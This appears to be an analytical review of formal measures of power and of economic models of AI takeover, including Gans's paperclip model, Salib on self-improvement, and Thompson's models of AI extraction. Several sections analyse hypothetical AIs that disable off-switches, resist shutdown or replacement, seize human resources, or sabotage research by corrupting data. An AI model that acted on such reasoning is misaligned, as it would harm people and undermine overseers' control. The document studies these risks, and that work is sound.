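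The same game shows that acting on someone's behalf may not help them. If only two of the peasants maximise their joint gain, they work less and the wage rises to 5.75. The other two respond by working more and get 22.6 each, while the first two get 11.3 each, less than when everyone acted separately. De Luca's ratio can be negative, which happens when one player's attempt to help another leaves the other worse off than an attempt to hurt them would.

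With the preference space, the modeller no longer has to choose which alternative preferences to consider, but must still decide how to treat games with several equilibria. De Luca averages over the equilibria that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates. A broader version of his ratio also averages over mixed attitudes, which requires the modeller to put the players' payoffs on a common scale. If the modeller multiplied all Ben's payoffs by ten, a player who gave equal weight to Ann's and Ben's payoffs would act mostly for Ben.

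### The average value of having options

In the earlier example, Ann's well let her do more without taking anything from Ben. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines this kind of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

They use a Markov decision process, which lists the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function R gives every state a number and represents one possible goal. The discount factor γ determines how much the agent values later rewards. If the agent starts in state s and acts as well as possible, V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward it can expect. Turner and colleagues then average over many possible goals:

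POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average reward per period.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that can reach only one state and must stay there has a POWER of 0.5, the expected reward of that state. If it can choose among three states and stay in the one with the highest reward, its POWER is the expected maximum of the three rewards, 0.75. In general, an agent that can choose among n states has a POWER of n/(n + 1).

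POWER depends on the arrangement of the states as well as their number. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is or visit a second state, but must return after one period. If the agent is very patient, its POWER is about 0.58, compared with 0.67 if it could stay in either state.

Suppose Ann finds a mountain path that increases her number of choices from one to three. Her POWER rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but she has extracted nothing. If she instead locks two of Ben's three doors, his POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.5, but she has gained nothing. If she steals grain that doesn't let her reach any new state, she has extracted a resource without increasing her POWER.

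Each additional choice adds less to POWER than the one before (the second adds 0.17, the tenth only 0.009), whereas every kilo of stolen grain adds equally to the amount extracted. POWER also depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. If Ann can have her grain in a red sack or a blue one, and the modeller counts these as separate states with independent rewards, she has two choices instead of one.

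The distribution of goals can even reverse the ranking. If the only goal under consideration is to be in a dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. In one small environment, an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is a dead end it must enter directly. They show that avoiding the dead end is best for at least half of these reassignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power (2022)* strengthens this to at least three quarters.

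### When several agents have options

An agent's options usually depend on what others do. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends the definition by holding the other players' strategies fixed. A player's POWER is then the highest payoff they could get by changing their own strategy, averaged over their possible goals.

Suppose Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins 1 if the sides match, and Ben wins 1 if they don't. If both always show heads, Ann wins every time, so her POWER is 1. But Ben could win every time by switching to tails, so his POWER is also 1. The two add up to 2, although there is only one prize. If both choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can get more than 1/2 on average, so the total is 1.

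Stavrianos proves that this holds more generally. If the players' rewards always add up to the same amount, their combined POWER is at least that amount, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium. When Ben stops making mistakes, Ann loses the power to exploit them. The result suggests that competent rivals must compete for POWER as they do for resources. One commenter objected that this was fairly obvious, and that the definition creates a new problem by requiring the modeller to know everyone's strategies.

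Turner, who supervised the project, pointed out in the same discussion that the definition doesn't cover commitment. Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other, and one visibly tears off her steering wheel. The other then has to swerve to avoid a crash. A measure that takes the other player's strategy as given leaves out this ability to change it.

Turner later added a warning to the copy of Stavrianos's post on his own website. He wrote that it is a mistake to treat the reward function used to train an AI system as the system's goal, because rewards adjust its behaviour during training and don't necessarily become something it pursues. His point weakens any inference from the mathematics about what a trained system will do, but it doesn't affect POWER as a measure of options.

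### Positions that cannot be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that rewards add up over time. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries available to the agent, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. He then asks whether an agent whose goals we know nothing about would tend to choose the more powerful of two positions.

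He defines "more powerful" in four ways. The simplest is inclusion, in which the stronger position offers every lottery that the weaker one does and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the stronger position. The second is interiority, in which the stronger position offers every lottery that the weaker one does, along with every small change in that lottery's probabilities. An agent with random goals is then almost certain to choose the stronger position, unless it has to give something up to do so.

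These conditions are very demanding, because most real choices close off some possibilities. Tarsney also considers two looser versions, in which he can relabel the outcomes before comparing positions. With relabelling, interiority still makes the stronger position more likely than not. Inclusion guarantees only that it is at least as likely, because the extra lottery may appeal only to agents who would have chosen that position anyway.

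No definition of this kind can rank every pair of positions. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. In position B, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent's goals | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
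| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent who is easy to please prefers A, which protects it from the one bad outcome, while an agent who is hard to please prefers B. So we need to know something about the agent's goals to decide which position is more powerful.

Extraction has an advantage here if there is only one resource, since 5 kilos of grain is always more than 4. But if one ruler takes 5 kilos of grain and another takes 5 litres of oil, we need a price or a utility function to compare them.

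Tarsney also gives an example in which option-based power differs greatly from power over others. Some friends ordering a pizza all want the same toppings, but each would defer to anyone who suggested something else. Each can therefore bring about any outcome with certainty, so they all have what Tarsney calls absolute power at the same time. They couldn't all have the power to take the whole pizza from the others if the others were trying to take it too. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly a matter of rivalry once people want different things and stop deferring.

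The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions make power useful by definition, such as defining it as the ability to pursue one's goals effectively without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his results have further consequences, for example that an agent will accept some risk to gain a position that is stronger in the sense of interiority. The extraction definition avoids Gallow's objection because the ability to take resources may not be worth having. In the contest models, arms can use up everything the two sides are fighting over.

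### Human power in bits

Option-based measures usually assume that an agent makes the best use of its options, which people often don't. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that allows for such mistakes. They want AI systems to increase human power without guessing what anyone currently wants.

For each goal g that a person might have, the system estimates V(g), the probability that she would achieve it if she tried. The estimate takes into account her knowledge, her mistakes and what other people are likely to do. Her power is

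W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

with the sum taken over all her possible goals. If she can reliably achieve any one of eight goals, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Heitzig and Potham choose a value of ζ above 1 so that reliable options count for more. If ζ is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, is worth 0 bits.

More options can leave a person with less power. Suppose each option achieves a different goal, and she is more likely to choose the wrong one as the list gets longer. In Heitzig and Potham's model, she has the most power with (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably she chooses and ζ sets how strongly the measure of power favors reliable success. If β is 3 and ζ is 2, that is about 19 options, which give her 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options she has only 1.5 bits.

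The measure also differs from extraction in how it treats losses. Taking 1,000 from a billionaire extracts more than taking someone's last bus fare, but it can reduce power less. The billionaire may still be able to achieve every goal he could before, so his power in bits hardly changes, while the person who loses her bus fare may no longer be able to get to work.

Heitzig and Potham combine the scores in a way that protects people with little power. If someone has only 1 bit of power, taking it away outweighs any gain to another person who already has at least 1 bit. They tested the approach with a robot in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go.

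A test with one simulated person is weak evidence of how the measure would work in a society. The measure requires a model of the world, a list of possible goals, and assumptions about people's habits, mistakes and beliefs about each other. Heitzig and Potham also list doubtful behaviour that the measure could encourage. A robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more, or disable a button that would destroy it. It might also gain more power than the people it helps without taking anything from them, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

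### Inputs and uses of each account

| Account | What the modeller must supply | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Who can take what from whom, at what cost, and a baseline | Who gains resources at whose expense? |
| Influence (Dahl, Harsanyi) | B's behaviour with and without A's intervention, plus the costs to both for Harsanyi's version | Can A change what B does, and how cheaply? |
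| Altering the game (Bardhan) | The original game, the changes A can make and the equilibria | Can A change B's outcome by changing the situation? |
| Voting indices | Votes, quota and how likely each combination of votes is | How often does a voter decide the result? |
| Counterfactual influence (Görlach and Motz) | Outcome probabilities and a set of alternative preferences | How much does the outcome depend on what a player wants? |
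| Preference space (De Luca) | Payoffs and a rule for choosing among equilibria | How much could one player help or harm another? |
| POWER (Turner and colleagues) | States, actions, a discount factor and a distribution of goals | How well could an agent achieve a typical goal from here? |
| Multi-agent POWER (Stavrianos) | The game, a distribution of goals and everyone's strategies | How much could a player get if the others didn't react? |
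| Sets of lotteries (Tarsney) | The lotteries available in each position | Which position would an agent with unknown goals tend to choose? |
| Human power in bits (Heitzig and Potham) | A world model, possible goals, and people's habits, errors and beliefs | How many goals could a fallible person reliably achieve? |

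## Modelling an AI as the strongest agent: Gans's paperclip model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly all intellectual work, it might turn the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Even without any hostility toward people, it would have a use for everything they need. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, used economic theory to work out what must be true for this to happen. He chose the jungle model because an AI that can take what it wants has no need to trade.

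### An AI stronger than everyone

The model has a person at every level of strength from 0 to 1, and a person of strength s starts with f(s) units of a single resource. The AI starts with nothing and uses resources only to make paperclips. As in the original jungle, taking uses up no resources and agents cannot form coalitions, but here an agent can take from any number of weaker agents at once.

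Under Proposition 1, the AI takes everything if its strength is greater than 1, which makes it stronger than every person, and if it would still gain from the last unit when it already has all the others. If there were 100 units and the AI had a use for only 70, people would keep 30.

Gans calls the proof trivial, and with unlimited wants it nearly is. But his written definition of equilibrium lets agents take from weaker agents and not from the unclaimed stock. Under that wording, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to hold anything, because no weaker agent has anything to take. Piccione and Rubinstein's definition avoids this problem by letting agents take unclaimed goods too.

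The model also has to assume that people have limited wants, although Gans does not say so. Otherwise, as in any jungle, the strongest person would own everything before anyone switched on the AI. Proposition 1 therefore describes a change from strong agents who stop taking once their wants are met to an AI that keeps taking.

### Learning to use more kinds of resource

A paperclip factory needs metal and machines but can't use most other things, so Gans lets the AI spend resources on research into making paperclips from other materials. If it spends θ on research, it can use r(θ) units in total, including the θ it spent. This leaves r(θ) − θ for paperclips, and the AI stops adding research when one more unit of it would make only one more unit usable.

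Suppose r(θ) is 12 times the square root of θ. The AI then uses 36 units for research, which gives it access to 72 of the 100 units, and makes paperclips from the 36 that remain after research. People keep the other 28 units, because learning to use them would take more resources than it would add. If research were more productive, with 16 in place of 12, the AI would put about 39 units into research, gain access to all 100 and make paperclips from about 61. An insatiable AI that is stronger than everyone may therefore still leave people some resources, if those resources are hard enough to turn into paperclips.

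### When the AI has to buy its strength

An AI that someone has just switched on to make paperclips would have no special ability to take things or to defend what it has. Gans therefore sets its initial strength at 0 and lets it buy more. Strength y costs c(y), and each further increase costs at least as much as the one before. The means could be anything from clever trading to violence. The AI doesn't value strength for its own sake, so it chooses y to maximise what it can take minus what the strength costs:

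∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y).

The integral is the total held by everyone weaker than y. A little more strength gains the AI the holdings of the next person up, f(y), and raises its cost at the rate c′(y). The AI keeps adding strength as long as f(y) is larger than c′(y).

Suppose people hold 100 units, spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1, so that the weakest tenth hold 10 and the weakest half hold 50. Then f(s) is 100 at every strength. If reaching strength s uses 40s² units, the amount used rises at a rate of 80s, which is always below 100, so the AI goes to the maximum strength of 1. It takes all 100 units, uses 40 to build strength and has 60 left for paperclips. If reaching strength s uses 80s² units instead, the amount used rises at a rate of 160s, which reaches 100 at a strength of 0.625. The AI stops there, and the strongest 37.5% of people keep their holdings.

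| Cost of strength s | Strength the AI chooses | Taken | Spent on strength | Left for paperclips | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40s² | 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 80s² | 0.625 | 62.5 | 31.25 | 31.25 | 37.5 |
| 200s² | 0.25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

In the first row, people lose 100 units and the AI gains only 60. As in the contest models, acquiring the means to take resources uses up some of what the two sides could have had. Gans stresses that the outcome is catastrophic for people if the AI uses the resources it needs to become the strongest agent, even if it doesn't turn everything into paperclips.

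In the second row, the moderately high cost of strength protects the strongest people only if they have no interest in what the AI has taken from everyone else. At a strength of 0.625, the AI is weaker than they are, so by the rules of the jungle any of them could take its 31.25 units. If they would, that strength is worth nothing to the AI. It would do better at the top, where it would take 100 units, spend 80 and keep 20, provided that nobody robbed it on the way up.

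People are also passive under this cost function. They can't make it harder for the AI to gain strength by spending on their own defence, as rivals do in a contest model, and they can't form alliances, as agents do in a pillage game. If an AI had overtaken only the weakest tenth of people, the rest could easily defeat it together, but the model doesn't allow for this.

### The two conditions of Proposition 2

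Proposition 2 gives two conditions and states that either is enough for the AI to go to the top:

1. f′(s) ≤ c″(s) at every strength, and f(1) > c′(1).
2. f(s) > c′(s) at every strength.

The second condition means that every increase in strength brings in more than it costs. The first adds nothing, because it implies the second. It requires that the net gain from a further increase never grows as the AI gets stronger, and that this gain is still positive at maximum strength. The gain must then be positive at every lower strength too, which is the second condition. So only the second condition matters, and 40s² satisfies it while 80s² does not.

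The AI may also want to become the strongest agent when that condition fails. Suppose stronger people own more, with f(s) = 200s, and reaching strength s costs 60s. People hold 100 units in total, so the AI would net 40 by becoming the strongest. But the weakest 30% own so little that robbing them costs more than it yields. When the AI reaches a strength of 0.3, it has spent 18 units and taken 9.

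An AI without savings could never get past this stage, so Gans adds a financing requirement. At each level of strength, the resources the AI has taken so far must cover the cost of the next increase. He concludes that the first increase has to be free. He notes that philosophers usually suppose the AI would begin by persuading people or trading services with them.

This requirement makes the distribution of wealth important. If wealth is spread evenly and the cost is 40s², the AI can always pay. At a strength of 0.1, for example, it has taken 10 and spent 0.4. In the unequal example, it can't start on its own, but its shortfall is never more than 9, so a loan of 9 units would let it take all 100. If the strongest person owned everything, the AI would have nothing to take until it reached that person's strength, and any positive cost would stop it. The extreme inequality that unlimited human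 wants would produce is therefore a barrier to an AI that starts poor, but not to one with a rich backer.

### When switching on an AI means losing control of it

Gans next defines the control problem for any agent that can switch on an AI. It arises when three conditions hold:

1. The AI and the agent that switches it on have different interests.
2. The AI wants more resources than the initial agent and everyone weaker hold between them.
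3. The AI is stronger than the initial agent.

The initial agent then loses everything it has. One proposed remedy is to let people keep an off-switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that an AI might leave the switch working if it shares its user's interests and thinks the user may know something it doesn't. Gans replies that a paperclip maker fails the first condition, because it doesn't share its user's interests and so has a reason to disable the switch.

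The second condition relies on an unstated assumption that the AI either always robs the weakest people first or never has enough. Suppose 100 units of resources are spread evenly across people with strengths from 0 to 1, and a person of strength 0.6 switches on an AI of strength 0.8. The maker and everyone weaker hold 60 units. If the AI wants 50 units, there is no control problem by the definition, but the AI can take from anyone weaker than 0.8, so it could start with its maker. If it wants 65, there is a control problem by the definition, even though the AI could take that much from the 80 units within its reach without robbing its maker.

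### Why the AI would not build a stronger one

So far, the AI has strengthened itself simply by spending resources. Gans then replaces this with two assumptions about how an AI improves. A1 is that an AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals. A2 is that increasing power requires capabilities specialised in accumulating power. Together, they mean a paperclip AI that wants to become more powerful must switch on a second AI devoted to accumulating power.

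He defends A1 by appealing to the division of labour, which Charles Babbage applied to mental work in 1832. A paperclip AI might build one specialist to do research, finding ways to turn wood into usable metal, and another to accumulate power, attacking buildings and pulling them down for their metal.

Proposition 3 states that no AI will switch on a power-accumulating AI unless accumulating power is already its own goal. The power-accumulating AI wants only strength, so it would use all its resources to gain more. If reaching strength s takes 40s² units of resources and 100 units are available, it would reach a strength of about 1.58, above that of the strongest person, and leave nothing for paperclips. The paperclip AI has no strength, so it could not object. It foresees this and refuses to switch on the other AI, just as a careful person would refuse to switch on the paperclip AI.

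The paperclip AI would still switch on a research AI with no power, because it could withhold resources from such an assistant. By the same proposition, the research AI would not switch on a power-accumulating AI either. Gans concludes that AIs would regulate themselves by staying powerless and getting resources only through voluntary trade, so they could not make people worse off.

The proof compares zero paperclips with "a positive number", but the model does not explain where the positive number comes from. The AI starts with no resources and no strength. If it refuses to switch on the second AI, it still has nothing, and in a jungle any person could take whatever it acquired. It therefore ends up with zero paperclips either way. To give the AI a reason to refuse, we have to add something to the model, such as an income of 10 units from selling paperclips and a legal system that stops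 people from taking that income.

The same gap affects a policy that Gans mentions with some sympathy, which would bar AIs from owning property. He suggests that AIs might keep to such arrangements because they gain more from the protection of property rights than they would from violating those rights. But an AI that may own nothing lacks the secure income that makes the refusal worthwhile.

The conclusion about trade is also too strong, because voluntary trade can hurt people who aren't part of it. For instance, the AI could buy so much steel that other buyers have to pay more for it.

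### Taking a chance on a successor

Proposition 3 treats the loss of control as certain. In a 2017 Digitopoly blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Gans said explicitly that the paperclip AI would hold back unless it were 100 percent certain that it could keep control.

A LessWrong thread about his argument, *AI and the paperclip problem*, rejects this. A paperclip AI could safely make a few paperclips or gamble on a successor that might make an astronomical number. If it values every paperclip equally, it should compare the expected number of paperclips from each option, and even a small chance of success may justify the gamble.

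In the worked example, the AI has a secure income of 10, and a successor would deliver 60 if it kept the right goal and nothing if it didn't. The AI does better on average by switching on the successor if the chance of success is above one in six. If success were worth a billion times the secure income, any chance above one in a billion would be enough. In the model as written, the secure income is zero, so any chance above zero is enough.

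An AI that valued each additional paperclip less than the last would be more careful. If its utility were the square root of the number of paperclips, it would need at least a 41% chance in the same example. The model allows either kind of AI, because it requires only that more resources never make the AI worse off. So whether the AI refuses depends on its attitude to risk and the size of the prize, and the model specifies neither. Bostrom's AI, which wants as many paperclips as possible, would take the chance.

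According to the thread, a paperclip AI also has less reason than people do to wait before building a superintelligence. Someone who is unsure whether she has solved the control problem can leave the task to others who share most of her values, but a paperclip AI knows that nobody else will build a superintelligence that makes paperclips.

A related difficulty is that people face the same control problem. By the logic of Proposition 3, they should never switch on the paperclip AI, but the blog post assumes that somebody will. If one careless engineer can create the danger, so can one AI that misjudges the risk. The proposition excludes this only on the assumption that a superintelligent AI understands every consequence. A person might also build a power-seeking AI on purpose, which Gans calls the greater risk in *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), a column for the economics site VoxEU.

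### Giving the successor the right goal

If the paperclip AI could build a successor that shared its goal, the first condition for a control problem would fail, and the AI would not need to gamble. The *AI and the paperclip problem* thread points out that an AI has code describing its goal. Copying that code seems much easier than turning human moral values into code. One reply is that the goal may not be in a separate module that the AI could copy and reuse.

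Gans considers a version of this objection, in which the paperclip AI might order its successor to gain power, hand over the resources and then stop. In the example with a cost of 40s², such a successor would stop at a strength of 1 and deliver 60. He answers that the successor could never be sure its job was finished. Switching itself off is irreversible, and if there is some chance that its parent will need it again, or will need more power, it has a reason to stay on and keep accumulating power, using resources its parent wants for paperclips.

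Bostrom had used the same reasoning about an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips, which might go on counting them forever. The answer works against a successor whose goal is to gather power for someone else, but not against one that shares the parent's goal of making more paperclips, because that successor would also lose paperclips by wasting resources on power. The two would conflict only if something went wrong in passing on the goal.

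### Improving without a successor

Proposition 3 depends mainly on A1, as Gans acknowledges. If an AI can improve itself while remaining a single agent committed to its original goal, Proposition 2 applies instead. Gans says that his paper can't settle whether such an AI is possible and that researchers should concentrate on this question. In his column, he accepts that Bostrom's catastrophe might follow if AIs can "just do it".

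Gans's defence of A1 supports only a weaker claim. He argues that a specialist would gain power faster than the paperclip AI could by itself, but then assumes that using specialists is the only way to gain power. Suppose the paperclip AI would use 80s² units to reach strength s on its own, whereas a specialist would use 40s². The paperclip AI can then leave the specialist switched off, reach a strength of 0.625 and make paperclips from 31.25 units, so the control problem would slow it down but not stop it.

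A2 is doubtful for a similar reason. Gans counts both violence and new ways of trading as means of acquiring resources from others. An AI that learns to persuade customers to buy paperclips may also have learned to persuade them to hand over their savings. If ordinary competence also makes an AI stronger, it can gain power without trying to. Research is then no longer clearly the safe kind of improvement, since a better way to dismantle buildings, for example, can also be used as a weapon.

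An AI might also be strong from the start. If its owners gave it control of money, machines or weapons equivalent to a strength of 0.3, it could take 30 of the 100 units without improving. If they gave it a strength above 1, Proposition 1 would apply again. An initial strength of 0 may describe a new paperclip machine fairly well, but it poorly describes a system that an army or a bank installs because of what it can already do.

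### Salib's argument without A1

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Peter Salib (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without Gans's assumptions, which he considers highly contestable. He argues that an improved AI threatens the original even if the original makes it by changing its own code. His argument requires only that the AI act as if it had "goals" and "fears", so these terms can be metaphors.

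An AI, AI1, might create a more capable AI2. If AI1's goal is to increase the number of paperclips it makes itself, giving AI2 an exact copy of that goal turns AI2 into a competitor, because AI2 will care only about the paperclips AI2 makes. Salib thinks such self-referring goals are likely, because a training process has to reward an AI for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere in the world.

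If AI1 gives both of them the same goal for total paperclips, it faces a problem called goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns to pursue something that was only correlated with its training objective. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which used up a key, in environments with more chests than keys. When they put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value keys for themselves. Similarly, AI1 might have learned to value bending metal into paperclips, while AI2, after training on the same objective, might learn to value casting them. AI1 would then consider AI2 a failure, even though AI2 would make more paperclips.

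This strengthens the reply about separate modules. AI1 can copy the written objective, but its real goal is spread across billions of numerical parameters. AI1 would have to learn to interpret them, which human researchers cannot yet do either.

Salib considers safer routes too. An AI could make many exact copies of itself, but a large group may behave in ways that none of its members intended, and copies with goals that refer to themselves would compete. It could also run on faster hardware. Salib accepts that this is fairly low-risk, but objects that it could require conspicuous steps, such as building a chip factory, which people might notice and stop. That is a reason to expect slower improvement, and it applies only if people aren't already building the chips for the AI.

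### The order in which abilities arrive

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: self-improvement, recognising the risk of self-improvement, and alignment, which here means making sure that an improved AI keeps the original's goals. Salib works through all six possible orders.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | First estimate of the danger |
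|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves, then pauses when it sees the risk | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

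He expects the third order because he expects easier problems to be solved first. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, if AIs have any say in it, progress will level off for a time once they are about as capable as people.

He also argues that the dangerous orderings are less worrying than they look. Alignment would arrive before self-improvement only if it were the easier problem. People can already improve AI, so in that case they would probably be close to solving alignment themselves.

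That step treats alignment as one problem, but it may be two. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* compares how hard it is for people to align an AI with human goals and for an AI to align a successor with its own. A commenter on the forum post *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* expects the second to be substantially easier, because two minds produced by machine learning are likely to resemble each other more than either resembles a human mind. If so, an AI could solve its own alignment problem long before people solved theirs, and its restraint would end while people were still vulnerable.

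Another commenter considers several competing AIs that must each choose between improving quickly and keeping their goals stable. The AIs that care least about keeping their goals would then improve first and spread furthest. This is a serious problem for both arguments because caution in most AIs gives little protection if the incautious ones become the strongest.

Salib replies to the arms-race version of this worry. He thinks AIs may be able to cooperate better than people can, for example by showing each other their code, and that there may be only a few of them at first. They might also stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their programs. But an AI that could secretly sabotage research laboratories would already have a good deal of power over people. Salib accepts that AIs could be dangerous without improving themselves, through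 cyberattacks, deception or help with weapons.

### AI systems that help to build their successors

Reed (2026) writes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems are starting to build themselves, although he denies that automating research would be enough to produce superintelligence. Building AI this way fits one part of A1, because improvement comes through a new model that an earlier one helped to build. The earlier model therefore has a successor that could pose a problem for it.

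It doesn't fit the part about targeted goals. Salib notes that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at many tasks and worse at few or none, and that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in the same way. A successor like this may be better at both research and power instead of specializing in one, so an AI that followed Proposition 3 could not accept the harmless assistant and refuse the dangerous one. It would have to refuse nearly every successor or give up the protection the proposition describes.

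In Gans's model, the paperclip AI decides whether to activate its successor. But when a company uses AI systems in its research, the company decides whether to train the next system and whether to run it. An AI that wanted to prevent this would have to refuse the work or sabotage it, and Gans's model includes neither option.

The evidence is less clear for Salib's prediction. He observed in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain the risks of misaligned AI but did not yet seem very good at machine learning research. If later systems can do more of that research, the abilities are arriving in the order he expected. But being able to explain the risks has evidently not stopped AI systems from working on their successors. This doesn't refute Salib, because he was writing about AIs that have their own goals and some say in the matter, and systems that do research on instruction may have neither. Still,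 the growing use of AI in AI research is no evidence that AIs will regulate themselves.

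## Other models of AI systems that take, trade or hold back

Gans's paperclip AI holds back because a stronger successor might escape its control. In other models, an AI has different reasons to hold back, or none. The AI's choice depends largely on whether people produce more for it than it could get from the land, energy and materials they use.

### Using a place the AI does not care about

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model to examine claims like this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

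The model divides the universe into regions. An agent chooses an action in each region, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones that it can spend in any region. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, and its utility is the sum of these values. It is indifferent to a region if that region's value is the same whatever happens there.

If the agent can get resources from such a region without permanently losing any of its own, and the new resources let it do better elsewhere, then every best plan takes resources from the region. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region. For example, if disturbing the region would lose the agent at most 5 units of utility, and the resources are worth 8 elsewhere, the agent takes them.

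Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can permanently scramble a bit to gain one unit of energy, and spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110, and the rest of the universe has ten 0s. Without using the people's region, the agent can make five 1s, because it must scramble one bit for each bit it changes. If it also scrambles the people's four bits, it can make seven. An agent that cared most about the people's region would change it to 1111 instead of scrambling it, so people who wanted 0110 would still lose it.

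Plentiful energy elsewhere therefore does not protect people, because the agent can use that energy and the Earth's too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent would leave people alone only if stripping their region used more resources than it yielded. They find this implausible for the Earth, where each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. For the same reason, the agent trades only while trade yields more than taking.

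The result requires that taking resources returns at least as much as it uses, without delaying anything more valuable. The agent cares only about the final state, so it doesn't mind waiting for a return. An impatient agent with a limited number of machines might send them all to the asteroids first and leave the Earth for later. People also have no choices of their own in this model. Any resistance or offer they make is one of the effects the agent foresees.

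### When people can punish theft

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) models people as able to make choices. He accepts that an AI might want resources and care nothing for human welfare, and asks when it would still take less than everything.

In his first case, the AI needs zinc for paperclips and people own the zinc. The AI can buy it or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather buy than steal and be punished. People punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than from the theft itself. If they would lose 10 from the theft and 6 from punishing it, the AI expects to be punished and buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, the AI steals.

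This case depends on people being strong enough to punish the AI, so Thompson then removes that assumption.

### Moving to another AI

Suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other places. If it steals everything, it gets S this year. People then permanently move some of their production to a rival, so the AI gets only s in each later year. If it takes less, people stay and it gets T every year. Thompson assumes that S > T > s.

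If δ is the AI's discount factor, taking part of the output every year is worth T/(1 − δ), while stealing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore holds back if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is what the AI gains this year by stealing everything, and the left side reflects the income it loses later. If S is 50, T is 25 and s is 5, the AI holds back when δ is at least 25/45, or about 0.56.

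This works only if the rivals do not take everything from newcomers and the first AI cannot stop people from leaving. An AI that can ignore every government may also be able to close a border. Thompson therefore considers a case where nobody can leave, either because the AIs collude or because one is much stronger than the rest.

### Living under a single AI

A single AI, like Olson's stationary bandit, has an encompassing interest in what people produce. It holds back under the same condition as before, but here taking more lowers its later income because people produce less rather than leave.

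Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, because a digital system has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed designing AIs that care only about the near future, but he warns that this could backfire, because an AI that cared only about this year would take everything. A patient AI might even commit itself to a fixed tax schedule so that people felt safe to invest.

But an AI that could run forever may still expect its makers to shut it down. This could make it impatient, as Olson's ruler is when he is likely to lose power. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that an AI that knows a new version will replace it may have an urgent reason to act against people, even if its plan might fail.

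### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take from people. He adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

People first choose whether to produce a surplus or only enough to live on. The AI would steal any surplus, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI can then steal that small amount, ignore people, or pay now for zinc they will make later. It would rather ignore them than steal so little, because it has better uses for its time.

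If ignoring people is worth I to the AI and buying zinc is worth E, the AI pays in advance when

β ≥ I/E,

where β is its discount factor for the time until delivery. If I is 15 and E is 20, for example, β must be at least 0.75.

If the AI pays in advance, people don't have to trust it, but it has to trust them to deliver the zinc. Thompson says they would always deliver, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had. But his payoffs leave out the effort of making the zinc. Suppose the payment is worth 20 to people, the effort lowers their payoff by 8, and the AI could take only 3 from people who broke the deal. They would have 12 if they delivered and 17 if they didn't. The AI would foresee this and refuse to pay. The deal would work only if the AI could punish people more severely, but then it might force them to work instead.

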